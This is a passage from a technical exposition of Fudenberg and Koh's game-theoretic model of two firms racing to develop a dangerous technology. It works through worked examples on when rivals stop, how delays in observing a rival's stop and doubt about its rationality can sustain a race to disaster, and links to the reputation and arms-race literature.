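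The result that the two firms stop at different levels also depends heavily on the assumption that a firm cannot restart. If disaster lies at a fixed but unknown level, the firm at 3.92 could safely catch up to its rival at 4.17, and would want to as soon as the rival stopped. A rival that foresaw this would have less reason to stop at 4.17, because its lead would not last.

### Stronger rivalry and greater danger

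The profit function affects the ceiling only through the profit growth of a tied firm, and the lower bound only through profit growth against a rival at level 0. Stronger rivalry can therefore move the two bounds in opposite directions. The next table varies γ in the prize contest and keeps everything else as before. Where the firms do not stop together, the figures are again for the equilibrium in which they expect a particular firm to stop first.

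| γ | Coordinated threshold | Monopoly threshold | Frozen-rival threshold | Where the firms stop | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | both at 1.01 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.95 | 2.53 | both at 2.53 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.91 | 3.47 | both at 3.47 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.60 | 4.68 | 3.92 and 4.17 | 88% |
| 3 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 5.49 | 3.89 and 4.24 | 89% |

As customers become more sensitive, the ceiling rises steadily because each of two tied firms always has the other half of the market left to win. The monopoly threshold rises at first because more sensitive customers are easier to win from a less advanced rival. It then falls because the monopolist wins nearly all of the very sensitive customers within a level or two and has little more to gain.

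In this example, most of the harm from rivalry comes with the first modest increase in γ. As γ goes from 2 to 3, the ceiling rises by 0.81 of a level, but the frontier hardly moves. The frontier never exceeds the ceiling, but it can stop well below it when competition is fierce.

A higher hazard at every level lowers each bound that is not already zero. If the hazard in the original example starts at 40 percent instead of 20, the monopoly threshold falls from 1.91 to 0.94, the frozen-rival threshold falls from 3.47 to 1.73, and the coordinated pair does not start at all.

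The effect on total risk is less intuitive. When the hazard grows exponentially at rate κ from a starting value λ₀, the hazard added up on the way to a threshold is

(hazard at the threshold − λ₀)/κ.

In the prize contest, a tied firm accepts a hazard of up to 0.8, whatever the initial hazard. Doubling the initial hazard from 20 to 40 percent therefore lowers the chance of disaster on the way to the ceiling from 78 to 63 percent. Halving it to 10 percent raises that chance to 83 percent, because the firms continue to level 5.2.

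In this example, a safety improvement that halves the hazard at every level would therefore make disaster slightly more likely. The coordinated pair would also take more total risk, but because the larger profits were worth it. The result depends on how the hazard changes from level to level. If an improvement instead made the danger rise more steeply beyond a certain level, firms could stop at that level and face less danger on the way there.

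### Two markets where the monopolist is a misleading comparison

The gap between the monopoly and frozen-rival thresholds is large in the prize contest, but it can be small in the previous section's market with falling costs. Fudenberg and Koh set the maximum price at 5, the unit cost at level x to e^(−x), and the hazard at a constant 0.5. The maximum price is more than twice the initial unit cost of 1, so even a firm far behind keeps selling.

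The monopolist stops when 4c/(6 − 2c) = 0.5, which happens once its cost c has fallen to 0.6, at level 0.511. A firm tied with a rival whose level stays fixed stops when 4c/(5 − c) = 0.5, at a cost of about 0.556 and level 0.588. The chance of disaster on the way is about 23 percent under monopoly and 25 percent under competition, so competition seems to do almost no harm compared with monopoly.

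For a coordinated pair, though, profit growth is 2c/(5 − c), which is exactly 0.5 at the initial cost of 1 and lower afterwards. The pair therefore stops at zero and runs no risk, as does a merged owner, whose profit grows at the same rate. The pair only narrowly decides against developing, since with a hazard of 0.4 it would develop to level 0.18. At that hazard, the monopolist would develop to 0.69 and the frozen-rival threshold would be 0.79.

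In Fudenberg and Koh's calculations for this market, both competitors stop at the ceiling. Each firm that survives then earns 23 percent more than at the start. The extra profit does not make up for the 25 percent chance of losing everything, so each firm is up to 8 percent worse off than if neither had begun.

A bigger market makes the firms stop earlier. Raising the maximum price from 5 to 7 lowers the frozen-rival threshold from 0.588 to 0.251, and at a maximum price of 9 nobody develops the technology. Firms in a large market already have wide profit margins, so a further cut in costs adds only a small percentage to their profits, all of which are at risk. A large market has the opposite effect in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model because the market there is the reward for building AGI, whereas in the model with falling costs the firms already earn from the market.

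The monopoly and frozen-rival thresholds can even coincide. Suppose that a firm at level x with a rival at level y earns e^(gx − dy). Its own progress raises its profit at rate g, and its rival's progress erodes it at rate d. Profit growth is g wherever the rival stands, so a firm facing a backward rival and a firm facing an equal one want to stop at the same level. With a hazard of λ₀e^(κx), that level is

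ln(g/λ₀)/κ.

The lower and upper bounds meet there, so both firms stop at that level in every equilibrium. A coordinated pair also takes the erosion into account, so it stops earlier, at ln((g − d)/λ₀)/κ, or at zero if g − d is no greater than λ₀.

With g at 0.5, d at 0.25 and the hazard from the prize contest, the competitors and the monopolist all stop at 2.29, having run a 53 percent chance of disaster. The pair stops at 0.56, having run a 12 percent chance. Comparing the competitors with Fudenberg and Koh's monopolist would show no effect of rivalry, because that monopolist also ignores the harm its progress does to its rival.

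### If a rival's progress lowers the return on one's own

Both bounds rest on the assumption that a rival's progress does not lower the proportional return on a firm's own progress. This looks doubtful at first because, in the market with falling costs, a rival's progress reduces the amount of money a firm gains from its next improvement.

However, it reduces the firm's existing profit by a larger proportion, and the decision to stop depends on the ratio of the two. A firm that has lost half its income to a rival has only half as much to lose in a disaster. The assumption therefore holds in that market and in the prize contest. Fudenberg and Koh point out that it holds whenever a firm's profit is the sum or product of a term for its own progress and a term for its rival's.

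It could fail in a market where customers need only one good product. Once a rival supplied it, further improvements by the other firm might add little even in proportion to its reduced profit. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples can show what would happen. Log profit in it is

Aψ(x) − Cψ(y) + Bψ(x)ψ(y), where ψ(x) = 1 − e^(−x).

A measures the gain from a firm's own progress, C the harm from its rival's, and B how the rival's progress changes the return on the firm's own. Fudenberg and Koh allow B to be zero or positive, but B is negative in the first row of the table. In the table, A is 2, C is 1 and the hazard is constant at 0.5. The chance of disaster on the way to each threshold is in brackets.

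| B | Coordinated threshold | Monopoly threshold | Frozen-rival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.21 (10%) | 1.39 (50%) | 1.00 (40%) |
| 0 | 0.69 (29%) | 1.39 (50%) | 1.39 (50%) |
| 0.5 | 1.23 (46%) | 1.39 (50%) | 1.57 (54%) |

When B is −1, the frozen-rival threshold falls below the monopoly threshold, and both competitors stop at the monopoly threshold, 1.00. Neither stops earlier, because a weaker rival now gives the other firm more reason to continue. If one firm stopped at level 0, its rival would go on to 1.39. Neither goes further, because each knows that if it stops at 1.00, the other will too.

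Competitors can thus stop before the monopolist, so the monopoly threshold is not a lower bound. Their total risk is 40 percent rather than 50. This is still four times the risk a coordinated pair would accept, because each firm ignores the profit it takes from the other.

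## What changes when a rival's stop is seen late

A firm that stops at the frozen-rival threshold can count on its rival to stop too, but only because the rival sees it stop. If the rival finds out late, it keeps developing in the meantime, which hurts the firm that stopped first. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as a random lag. Once a firm has stopped, its rival finds out at a constant rate ω, called the monitoring speed. The average lag is 1/ω, so a monitoring speed of 2 per year means an average lag of six months.

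News that a rival has stopped is always true, but the firm hearing it does not learn when the rival stopped. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still developing or has stopped unnoticed. Firms in the model respond only to this news, though real firms might also learn from their own profits. A rival's progress erodes a firm's profit, so the firm's profit starts to grow faster when the rival stops, and a firm that tracked its own sales could work out why. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a related delay, which Fudenberg and Koh attribute to the gap between firms' internal and released models.

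### The firm that stops first

Suppose both firms have passed the frozen-rival threshold and one of them stops. Its capability stays fixed while its rival's rises, so its profit shrinks. The danger continues, because the frontier is still advancing. Relief comes only when the rival finds out and stops too. The rival does so at once, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that beyond the threshold a tied firm's profit growth never again exceeds the hazard. The danger then ends, and the firm that stopped first keeps whatever profit it has left. (Below the threshold, a rival that hears the news may continue until further development no longer pays.)

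The alternative is to race forever. Let D(s) be the factor e^(−r(s − t) − (Λ(s) − Λ(t))), which scales down a profit at date s for the wait since date t and for the chance of disaster in between. If both firms race forever from level t, each gets

V_R = ∫ D(s) π(s, s) ds, taken over all s from t onwards.

If a firm stops at t and its rival notices after a lag x, the firm gets

∫ D(s) π(t, s) ds + D(t + x) π(t, t + x)/r,

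where the integral runs from t to t + x. The first term is the shrinking profit during the lag, and the second is the safe income afterwards. The value of stopping first, V_S, is the average of this sum over all possible lags.

Both values are easy to calculate when profit is e^(gx − dy), the function from the previous section in which a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate g and its rival's progress erodes it at rate d. Fudenberg and Koh set g at 0.5, d at 0.25, the discount rate r at 0.1 and the hazard λ at a constant 1 per unit of time. The hazard exceeds g from the start, so the frozen-rival threshold is zero, and firms that saw each other at once would stop immediately. They suggest reading the example as a race that has already reached the threshold. (They also state a condition that r exceed g − d, which these numbers break, but every value below is still finite because the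 hazard exceeds g.)

All the values are proportional to current profit, so the comparison comes out the same at every level the firms might reach. Economists call such a setting stationary. With current profit set at 1, an income that shrinks at a constant rate k is worth 1/k, which gives three values:

- If both firms race forever, each firm's income grows at g but shrinks with discounting, danger and erosion. It is worth 1/(r + λ + d − g) = 1/0.85, or about 1.18.
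- If a firm stops and its rival never notices, the firm loses the growth and keeps the rest. Its income is worth 1/(r + λ + d) = 1/1.35, or about 0.74.
- If both firms stop at once, each keeps its income safely, which is worth 1/r = 10.

Stopping first is worth something between the last two values, depending on the monitoring speed. While its stop goes unnoticed, the firm has a chance ω per unit of time of exchanging its shrinking income for a safe one, so

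V_S = (1 + ω/r) / (r + λ + d + ω).

The next table applies this formula.

| Average lag | Chance that the rival notices before disaster strikes | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 0.88 |
| 15 | 6% | 1.18 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.68 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 9.41 |

### The critical monitoring speed

Stopping first is worth exactly as much as racing forever when (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + d + ω) equals 1/(r + λ + d − g). Solving for ω gives

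critical speed = rg / (λ + d − g).

With these numbers, the threshold speed is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, which means an average lag of 15 time units. At or below that speed, racing forever is an equilibrium. A firm gains nothing by stopping now if it expects its rival to race until news of the stop arrives. Planning to stop later does not help either. That plan is worth the same as racing forever plus the discounted gain from stopping at the later date, and that gain is never positive. In this equilibrium, both firms therefore continue and disaster is certain.

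A lag of 15 is long when the hazard is 1, because disaster then strikes after one time unit on average. At the critical detection speed, a firm that stops has only a 1 in 16 chance that its rival notices in time, yet it is no worse off than if it had raced. The firm loses about 0.44 if its stop goes unnoticed, but a successful stop brings a safe income worth many times more than the race. In this example, endless racing can sustain itself only if monitoring is very poor.

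In general, Fudenberg and Koh define the critical speed as the highest speed at which a firm at any level does no better by stopping first than by racing forever. If a firm would gain by stopping at even one level, endless racing is ruled out, because both firms would eventually reach that level if they survived. The levels are all alike in the stationary example but differ in the earlier ones.

In the contest for a prize, the hazard grows without limit. Once it is high enough, the race is likely to end so soon that even a small chance of the rival noticing a stop is worth more than continued growth. The critical speed is therefore zero, and endless racing cannot be an equilibrium. This gives little protection, however, because stopping first may become the better choice only at a very high level. With γ at 1 and an average lag of 15, it starts to beat racing forever at about level 4.25,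 compared with a frozen-rival threshold of 3.47, and the chance of disaster by then is 89 percent. With an average lag of 100, the firms would almost certainly not survive to reach the required level.

The critical speed is also zero in the market with falling costs and a constant hazard, but for a different reason. As costs approach zero, the remaining gains shrink, and eventually any chance of ending the danger is worth more than those gains. Endless racing can be an equilibrium only if the technology keeps raising profits without becoming ever more dangerous.

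### What makes racing forever easier or harder to sustain

The table changes the numbers in the stationary example. With a longer average lag than the one shown, racing forever is an equilibrium.

| Change | Critical speed | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 15 |
| Hazard of 2 instead of 1 | 0.029 | 35 |
| Erosion of 0.5 instead of 0.25 | 0.050 | 20 |
| Discount rate of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 0.133 | 7.5 |
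| Own growth of 0.75 instead of 0.5 | 0.150 | 6.7 |
| Own growth of 0.75 and erosion of 0.5 | 0.100 | 10 |

More danger lowers the critical speed because a firm that stops gives up future growth, and growth takes time. Doubling the hazard cuts the loss from an unnoticed stop from 0.44 to 0.12. It also makes the rival less likely to notice before a disaster, but at a monitoring speed of 1/15 the benefit falls only from 0.44 to 0.26. Stopping therefore becomes the better choice, but the firms are no safer, because any given lag is now more likely to end in disaster.

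Erosion works in a similar way. It does not discourage a firm from stopping first, even though that firm falls behind, because the rival's progress cuts into the firm's profit at the same proportional rate whether the firm stops or continues. Stopping also gives the firm a chance of ending the erosion, which lasts as long as the firm keeps racing.

This result depends on changing erosion alone. In the contest for a prize, when customers respond more strongly to a lead, a tied firm's own growth and the erosion both rise by γ/2. In the last row of the table, both rise by 0.25 and the critical speed goes up, so fiercer competition of this kind makes endless racing easier to sustain.

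The discount rate did not affect a single firm's decision to stop, but it matters when firms learn late that a rival has stopped. A higher rate favours racing, because a race that is likely to end soon in disaster brings in most of its income early, while safe income is spread over a long future. Doubling the rate cuts the value of the safe income from 10 to 5 but the value of racing only from 1.18 to 1.05. Faster growth also favours racing, since only a firm that continues benefits from it. With own growth of 0.75, racing is worth 1.67 and the value of stopping first is unchanged.

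### Waiting for the other firm to stop

Above the critical speed, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, but it would prefer that its rival stop first, so the contest becomes a war of attrition.

Suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop after an average lag of 1. A firm that stops first gets 4.68. If its equally advanced rival has just stopped instead, the firm can continue until it learns of the stop and then stop too, which is worth 6.88. It would have got 10 by stopping at the same moment as its rival, but it did not know the rival was stopping then. The difference between 6.88 and 4.68 is the prize for outlasting the rival.

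Faster monitoring shrinks this prize. The firm that stops second gains extra capability only during the lag, and the firm that stops first suffers erosion only during the lag. When ω is large, Fudenberg and Koh find that the prize is approximately

(g + d)/(rω),

which is 7.5/ω in the example. The cost of delay does not shrink. While both firms race, each loses value at an initial rate of (λ + d − g)/r, or 7.5 per unit of time out of a possible 10.

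In the textbook war of attrition from the first section, each firm quit at a rate equal to its cost of waiting divided by the prize. Here the cost is 7.5 and the prize is 7.5/ω, so the same formula gives a quitting rate of about ω. This is only a rough guide, because here a firm may be holding out against a rival that has already stopped, but it shows why firms give way sooner when news arrives faster. At an average lag of a hundredth of a time unit, the prize is about 0.07, and each firm would lose about ten times that by racing together for ten times the lag.

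### How far the frontier overshoots

Overshoot is how far the frontier goes past the frozen-rival threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when monitoring is fast enough, the expected overshoot in every equilibrium is at most a constant multiple of the average lag in seeing a rival's stop. So halving a short lag roughly halves this limit. As the lag shrinks to zero, the ceiling under perfect monitoring applies again.

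The theorem needs two conditions on what happens beyond the threshold. A rival's progress must always erode a tied firm's profit at some minimum proportional rate, K. The hazard plus the erosion suffered by a firm that has stopped must also never exceed some maximum, M. With e for the constant 2.718, the monitoring speed must exceed

ω_min = eM(r + M)/K,

and the expected overshoot is then at most

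1/ω + eM / (K(ω − ω_min)).

The proof compares stopping now with waiting. A firm that stops now loses at most a fraction M/ω of the value of a joint stop, because its losses last only until its rival sees the stop. If both firms continue, each loses at least a fraction K/e of that value per unit of time, at least for a period of length 1/(r + M). A firm willing to wait must therefore expect somebody to stop soon. The chance that both are still racing after such a period is at most ω_min/ω. The same argument applies to each later period, so the chance that both are still racing falls geometrically. Adding up the expected delays gives the second term of the bound. The first term, 1/ω, is the time the remaining firm takes to find out that its rival has stopped.

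In the stationary example, K is 0.25 and M is 1.25, so ω_min is about 18.35. The bound therefore applies only if the average lag is shorter than about 0.055 time units, and it is loose at speeds just above ω_min. At a speed of 20, it allows an expected overshoot of up to 8.3 levels, which the firms would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of surviving. At a speed of 100, the bound falls to 0.18 levels.

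Much of this looseness comes from the proof's worst-case constants. The proof uses a loss from joint delay of only K/e, or 9 percent of the value per unit of time, but in the example that loss starts at 75 percent. Fudenberg and Koh prove separately that, in the stationary setting, every equilibrium ends in finite time if ω exceeds 1/15. At speeds between 1/15 and 18.35, a 275-fold range, the firms are therefore sure to stop if they survive, but the theorem sets no limit on how far they go.

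The example's exact values close this gap. If the first stop comes at a constant rate c, continuing until then is worth at most

V_R + (1/r − V_R) · c/(c + 0.85).

This is less than the value of stopping first if the expected wait, 1/c, exceeds V_R(1/r − V_S)/(V_S − V_R). The same comparison holds at every level, so no other pattern of stopping allows a longer expected wait. Adding the average lag gives a bound on the overshoot at every speed above 1/15.

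One can also calculate an overshoot that firms could actually produce. Suppose both expect to stop together at some level past the threshold. A firm that stopped just before that level would give up growth without ending the danger much sooner, so it continues. If the level is too far away, a firm does better by stopping first, and the expectation of stopping together no longer holds. The table gives the furthest level at which it does hold, alongside the two bounds.

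| Average lag | Furthest joint stop | Bound from exact values | Fudenberg and Koh's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.35 | 60 | none |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.8 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.13 | 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.18 |

When the lag is short, overshoot shrinks in proportion to it, as the theorem states, but in this example the worst equilibrium overshoots far less than the theorem's bound suggests. With a lag of 1, the firms can still face a 59 percent chance of disaster before both stop at 0.88, although each would have preferred that both stop at the beginning.

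The theorem does not apply to the contest for a prize or the market with falling costs, because each violates one of its two conditions. In the contest, the hazard grows exponentially and exceeds the theorem's limit. In the market, a rival's further savings matter less and less as costs approach zero, so erosion falls below the required minimum. Near the threshold, quick news of a rival's stop should still discourage holding out in both cases.

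### Slow monitoring does not force a race

Below the critical speed, racing forever is one of several equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh note that it is the worst of them, and that equilibria in which both firms stop still exist.

In the stationary example, the simplest equilibrium is for both firms to stop immediately. If a firm is certain that its rival is stopping now, continuing would mean developing alone, with profit growing at 0.5 and a hazard of 1, so it does better to stop and get 10. At the critical speed, waiting for confirmation before stopping would be worth only 2.5. Each firm would stop even if news never came, because it already knows from the equilibrium what its rival is doing. Monitoring is therefore unnecessary when both firms already expect to stop together, though it matters to a firm that wants to change its rival's behaviour by stopping first.

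Even if stops were completely invisible, the firms could stop together at the frozen-rival threshold or any level above it, but not below. A firm that expected its rival to stop below the threshold would go further, since profit growth would still exceed the hazard. If it expected its rival to stop at a higher level, it would keep pace until then, because the rival's progress would keep the danger going anyway and a firm that is not ahead adds nothing to the danger by continuing.

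A lag in seeing a rival's stop can raise the frontier even if no firm passes the ceiling. In the prize contest with γ = 2, firms that saw each other's stops immediately stopped at about 3.92 and 4.17, because one firm could make its rival stop sooner by stopping early. If stops were invisible, firms would lose that reason to stop early. Both could then stop at the ceiling of 4.68, which would raise the chance of disaster from 88 to 94 percent.

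Which equilibrium the firms reach depends on what each expects of the other. Below the critical speed, a firm that expects its rival to stop immediately gets 10 by stopping too. If it expects its rival to race until it hears of a stop, its best choice is to do the same, which gets it 1.18. A firm can't end the race by stopping alone, because its rival would probably hear of the stop too late. Both firms would need a reason to change their expectations together, such as a stopping date that each believes the other will keep. A firm that suspects its rival will never be willing to stop would not believe in such a date.

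## What changes when a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop

Two firms can stop together, however slowly news travels, if each expects the other to stop on a particular date. That expectation depends on each firm being sure that its rival wants to stop once the danger is great enough. Fudenberg and Koh remove this certainty from their stationary example. Each firm is now either rational, with the payoffs used so far, or of a type that never stops. Each firm knows its own type and believes that its rival is rational with probability p.

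Perceived rationality is this belief written as odds, ℓ = p/(1 − p). A belief of 50 percent means odds of 1, and a belief of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. Fudenberg and Koh called it "trust" in their July draft.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, used a stubborn type like this to explain why a chain store might fight new competitors at a loss. The store faces one possible entrant in each of a series of separate markets. Fighting an entrant costs the store more than sharing the market with it. In the last market the store has nobody left to deter, so it shares. The entrant in the second-to-last market foresees this and enters too, and backward induction extends the argument to the first market.

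Kreps and Wilson then supposed that the entrants see a small chance that the store gains from fighting. This gives an ordinary store a reason to fight early entrants, because later ones may take it for a store that gains from fighting. In one of their examples, a chance of 1 in 10 keeps entrants out until only three markets remain, however many there were at the start.

A reputation for stubbornness helps the chain store by keeping rivals away, but it would not help a firm in the stopping game. A firm convinced that its rival will never stop gets 1.18 by racing on and only 0.74 by stopping, so it races on. A rational firm therefore gains nothing by pretending to be the type that never stops, and the doubt causes harm even though neither firm exploits it.

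### Stopping first and stopping together

A firm can stop first, without knowing whether its rival has stopped, and hope that the rival follows when it hears the news. Or both firms can stop on a date that each expects the other to keep.

In the second case, doubt creates a new temptation for a firm to keep developing past the date and stop only when it has confirmation that its rival stopped. This keeps the firm from being left behind if the rival is the type that never stops, but if the rival did stop, it prolongs the danger for both firms until the confirmation arrives.

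The value of waiting for confirmation follows from the same kind of calculation as the other values. Beside a rival that has already stopped, the firm's income grows at rate g, and discounting and danger reduce it at rate r + λ. At rate ω the news arrives and the firm exchanges this income for a safe one. Waiting is therefore worth

V_W = (1 + ω/r) / (r + λ − g + ω).

The table gives the payoffs at a monitoring speed of 0.5, or an average lag of 2. As before, g is 0.5, d is 0.25, r is 0.1, λ is 1 and current profit is 1. A rational rival races until it hears of a stop in the first two rows, and stops on the common date in the last two.

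| What the firm does | Payoff if the rival is rational | Payoff if the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Races forever | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stops first | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Stops on the common date | 10 | 0.74 |
| Lets the date pass and waits for confirmation | 5.45 | 1.18 |

A firm that stops first instead of racing gains 2.07 if its rival is rational and loses 0.44 if the rival never stops. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.44/2.07, or about 0.211, which is a probability of about 17 percent. Stopping on the common date instead of waiting for confirmation gains 4.55 if the rival is rational and loses the same 0.44 if it never stops, so the odds need only be 0.44/4.55, or about 0.096, which is a probability of about 9 percent.

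In general, let V₀ be the value of stopping beside a rival that never stops, here 0.74. With V_R for racing forever and V_S for stopping first, as before,

first-stop threshold = (V_R − V₀) / (V_S − V_R),

joint-stop threshold = (V_R − V₀) / (1/r − V_W).

Both fractions have the same numerator, the loss from stopping when the rival never follows. They differ in the denominator, which is what a firm gains if the rival is rational. At or below the critical monitoring speed of 1/15, a firm gains nothing by stopping first even if it knows its rival is rational, so no odds that the rival is rational are high enough to justify stopping first.

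A firm that believes there is a 12 percent chance that its rival is rational falls between the two thresholds. Stopping on the common date is worth 1.85 to it on average, and waiting for confirmation is worth 1.69, so it stops on that date. Without a common date, stopping first is worth only 1.04, less than racing, so the firm will not stop first.

### What happens at different odds

At a monitoring speed of 0.5, the two thresholds divide beliefs into three zones. If the odds are below 0.096, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. Fudenberg and Koh prove this by considering a firm that has heard no news. If its rival is the type that never stops, waiting for news gains the firm 0.44 compared with stopping now. If its rival is rational, and is either still developing or has stopped unnoticed, waiting loses at most 4.55 on average across those two cases. At such low odds, the possible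 gain outweighs the possible loss, so no rational firm stops before it hears news. Because there is no news until a firm stops, no firm ever stops.

This holds even if both firms are rational and would stop at once if each knew that the other was. They cannot find this out during the race, because a rational firm waiting for news behaves exactly like one that will never stop.

Slow monitoring alone only makes endless racing possible, whereas doubt about the rival can leave it as the only equilibrium.

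With odds between 0.096 and 0.211, stopping together and continuing to race are both equilibria. A rational firm will stop on the common date if the firms expect a common stop, and neither will stop first if they expect a race. The common date can be later than the present, since the firms learn nothing about each other while both are racing, but each delay exposes them to more danger.

Above 0.211, endless racing by two rational firms is no longer certain in any equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh show that the chance of it is at most

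(first-stop threshold / actual odds)².

This chance is about 4 percent at even odds and about 0.3 percent at odds of 4 to 1 (a belief of 80 percent). It also remains an equilibrium for the firms to stop together immediately, in which case the chance is zero.

The square arises because the race goes on forever only if both firms hold out. Suppose a rational firm holds out forever with probability s if it never hears that its rival has stopped. After a long silence, the rival puts the odds that this firm is rational and still racing at about sℓ. If sℓ exceeds the first-stop threshold, the rival does better by stopping first, and the race ends. An endless race is therefore possible only if each firm's s is at most the threshold divided by ℓ. The two firms decide independently, so the chance that both hold out is at most the square of that ratio.

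The bound covers only races that would never end. Two firms that are sure to stop eventually may still meet with disaster first.

### Why faster monitoring can hurt

Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. A firm also loses less by letting a common date pass and waiting for confirmation. In the example, a firm that waits loses 5/(ω + 0.6) if its rival has stopped, where ω is the speed of news. This loss is 4.55 at a speed of 0.5 and 0.47 at a speed of 10, while the protection against a rival that never stops is worth 0.44 at any speed. The next table gives the odds needed for each way of stopping, with the corresponding beliefs in brackets.

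| Monitoring speed | Average lag | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.074 (7%) | 2.15 (68%) |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.074 (7%) | 0.431 (30%) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.096 (9%) | 0.211 (17%) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.139 (12%) | 0.124 (11%) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.227 (18%) | 0.086 (8%) |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.924 (48%) | 0.056 (5%) |

The two thresholds both equal about 0.132 when the speed is about 0.914. At higher speeds the middle zone disappears. Every equilibrium is then an endless race if the odds are below the first-stop threshold, and the squared bound applies if they are above it.

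Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the double effect with firms whose odds are 0.09. At low speeds, these firms can stop together, although they may also race forever. Above a speed of about 0.43, each firm would rather wait for confirmation, so they no longer stop together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only above about 1.79, and disaster is certain at speeds between 0.43 and 1.79.

Suppose a regulator wants to help two such firms by shortening their average lag, which is 2.4. Halving it to 1.2 would eliminate the joint stop, their only way of stopping. Neither firm would be willing to stop first until the lag fell below about 0.56, and even then the joint stop would not return. One firm might stop at once, for instance, and the other might follow when the news arrived. If both were rational, they would still face a 36 percent chance of disaster before the news arrived, whereas an immediate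 joint stop would have ended the danger.

Firms with more confidence in each other fare better as news speeds up. At odds of 0.25, stopping first becomes worthwhile at a speed of about 0.42, and joint stopping doesn't fail until about 2.27. So the firms have at least one way to stop at every speed, and above 0.42 two rational firms no longer have an equilibrium in which ruin is certain.

Even if news of a stop arrived instantly, a firm would stop first only if it put the odds that its rival will ever stop at about 0.049 or higher, a probability of just under 5 percent. The monitoring speed required rises steeply near that limit, from about 6.7 at odds of 0.06 to about 113 at odds of 0.05. Below 0.049, no speed is enough, because even immediate news has no effect on a rival that will not respond to it.

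Slower monitoring also helps only up to a point. Once monitoring is slower than the erosion rate d, here 0.25, the joint-stop threshold stays at about 0.074. At such speeds, silence only slowly increases a firm's doubt that its rival has stopped. This growing doubt is outweighed by another effect: if the rival has in fact stopped, the firm has escaped erosion and has more income to protect. The tempting plan is therefore to delay stopping for a limited time instead of waiting indefinitely for confirmation. With odds of 0.05 and a monitoring speed of 0.1, a firm whose rival is supposed to stop today would do best to continue for about 2.6 time units and then stop even without confirmation.

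### Why so little confidence is enough in the example

In the example, a firm may stop even if it thinks its rival is ten times as likely to race forever as to be rational. It has little to lose, because racing is worth only 1.18, while a safe joint stop is worth 10. The confidence it needs that its rival is rational changes considerably with other parameter values. The beliefs below come from the same formulas, with the monitoring speed kept at 0.5.

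| Change | Belief needed to stop together | Belief needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 17% |
| Hazard of 2 instead of 1 | 2% | 7% |
| Hazard of 0.8 instead of 1 | 17% | 24% |
| Hazard of 0.6 instead of 1 | 45% | 38% |
| Discount rate of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 15% | 33% |
| Own growth of 0.75 instead of 0.5 | 24% | 37% |

The hazard matters most when it is only slightly above profit growth. At a hazard of 0.6 and growth of 0.5, a firm that develops alone for a while after its rival has stopped gains almost enough to offset the danger. It loses only 1.43 by waiting for confirmation, instead of 4.55, so it needs far more confidence to give up the option of waiting. Firms that have only just reached the frozen-rival threshold are in this position, and the low figures of 9 and 17 percent do not apply to them.

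The permanence of stopping also affects the thresholds, because a firm that stops cannot resume development if its rival fails to follow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, allows firms to resume, so a firm that pauses alone can limit its loss.

Disaster can remain likely even when the threshold for stopping is low. The danger ends only if both firms are rational. If each is independently rational with probability p, the chance of this is p². When p is 9 percent, two rational firms would stop together, but the chance that both are rational is less than 1 percent. Otherwise, at least one firm races on until disaster strikes. For an even chance that both are rational, p would have to be about 71 percent.

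This calculation assumes that p is the true frequency of rational firms. If rational firms are common but each underestimates the other, the low threshold is much more encouraging, because two rational firms can then stop together even though they doubt each other.

### A rival that sees less danger

A rational rival can behave like the type that never stops. Kreps and Wilson point out that entrants may be unsure of the chain store's costs, or of whether it has some other reason to enjoy a fight. In the stopping game, a firm could be unsure how dangerous its rival thinks the technology is. A rival that estimated the hazard at 0.4, below its profit growth of 0.5, would rationally continue even after learning that the other firm had stopped.

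Such a rival is just as bad for the firm that stopped as one that never responds to anything, because the stopped firm's income is worth 0.74 in either case. One can therefore read p as the chance that the rival estimates the hazard at more than 0.5, and the thresholds stay the same.

This reading fits less well when the hazard rises with capability, because a rival that doubts the danger may then stop late instead of never. Suppose profit has the same exponential form but the hazard is λ₀e^(κx), with κ = 0.4. If the rival believes the hazard at every level is half its true value, it will continue for ln(2)/0.4, or about 1.7, levels past the point where a well-informed firm would stop alone. The chance of disaster over those extra levels is 71 percent. Although that risk is high, stopping is less futile beside this rival than beside one that will certainly continue until disaster.

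A sceptic may also change its mind. Test results or a serious accident could persuade it that the hazard is higher than it thought, and this could raise p before anyone stopped. The model doesn't allow for this, because the danger is known from the start and the other type ignores it. The model also doesn't cover two firms that knowingly disagree about the danger, since its rational firms share the same estimates of the hazard and of how common stubborn rivals are.

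Opinions about danger also come in many degrees, and this could make cooperation far more fragile than a model with two types suggests. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that decide simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons. Each government probably prefers that neither does, but there is a small chance that it would arm whatever the other did. Only the government itself knows how inclined it is to arm, and that inclination can lie anywhere along a continuous range.

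A government already close to arming will arm because of the small chance that its rival is one of the few that always arm. That gives slightly more peaceful governments a reason to arm too, and the fear can spread through the whole range of governments. Baliga and Sjöström found conditions under which an arms race is the only equilibrium, however rare the governments that always arm. These conditions require each side to be uncertain enough about how much the other would gain or lose. The fear does not spread like this when there are only a few distinct types of government and the aggressive type is rare.

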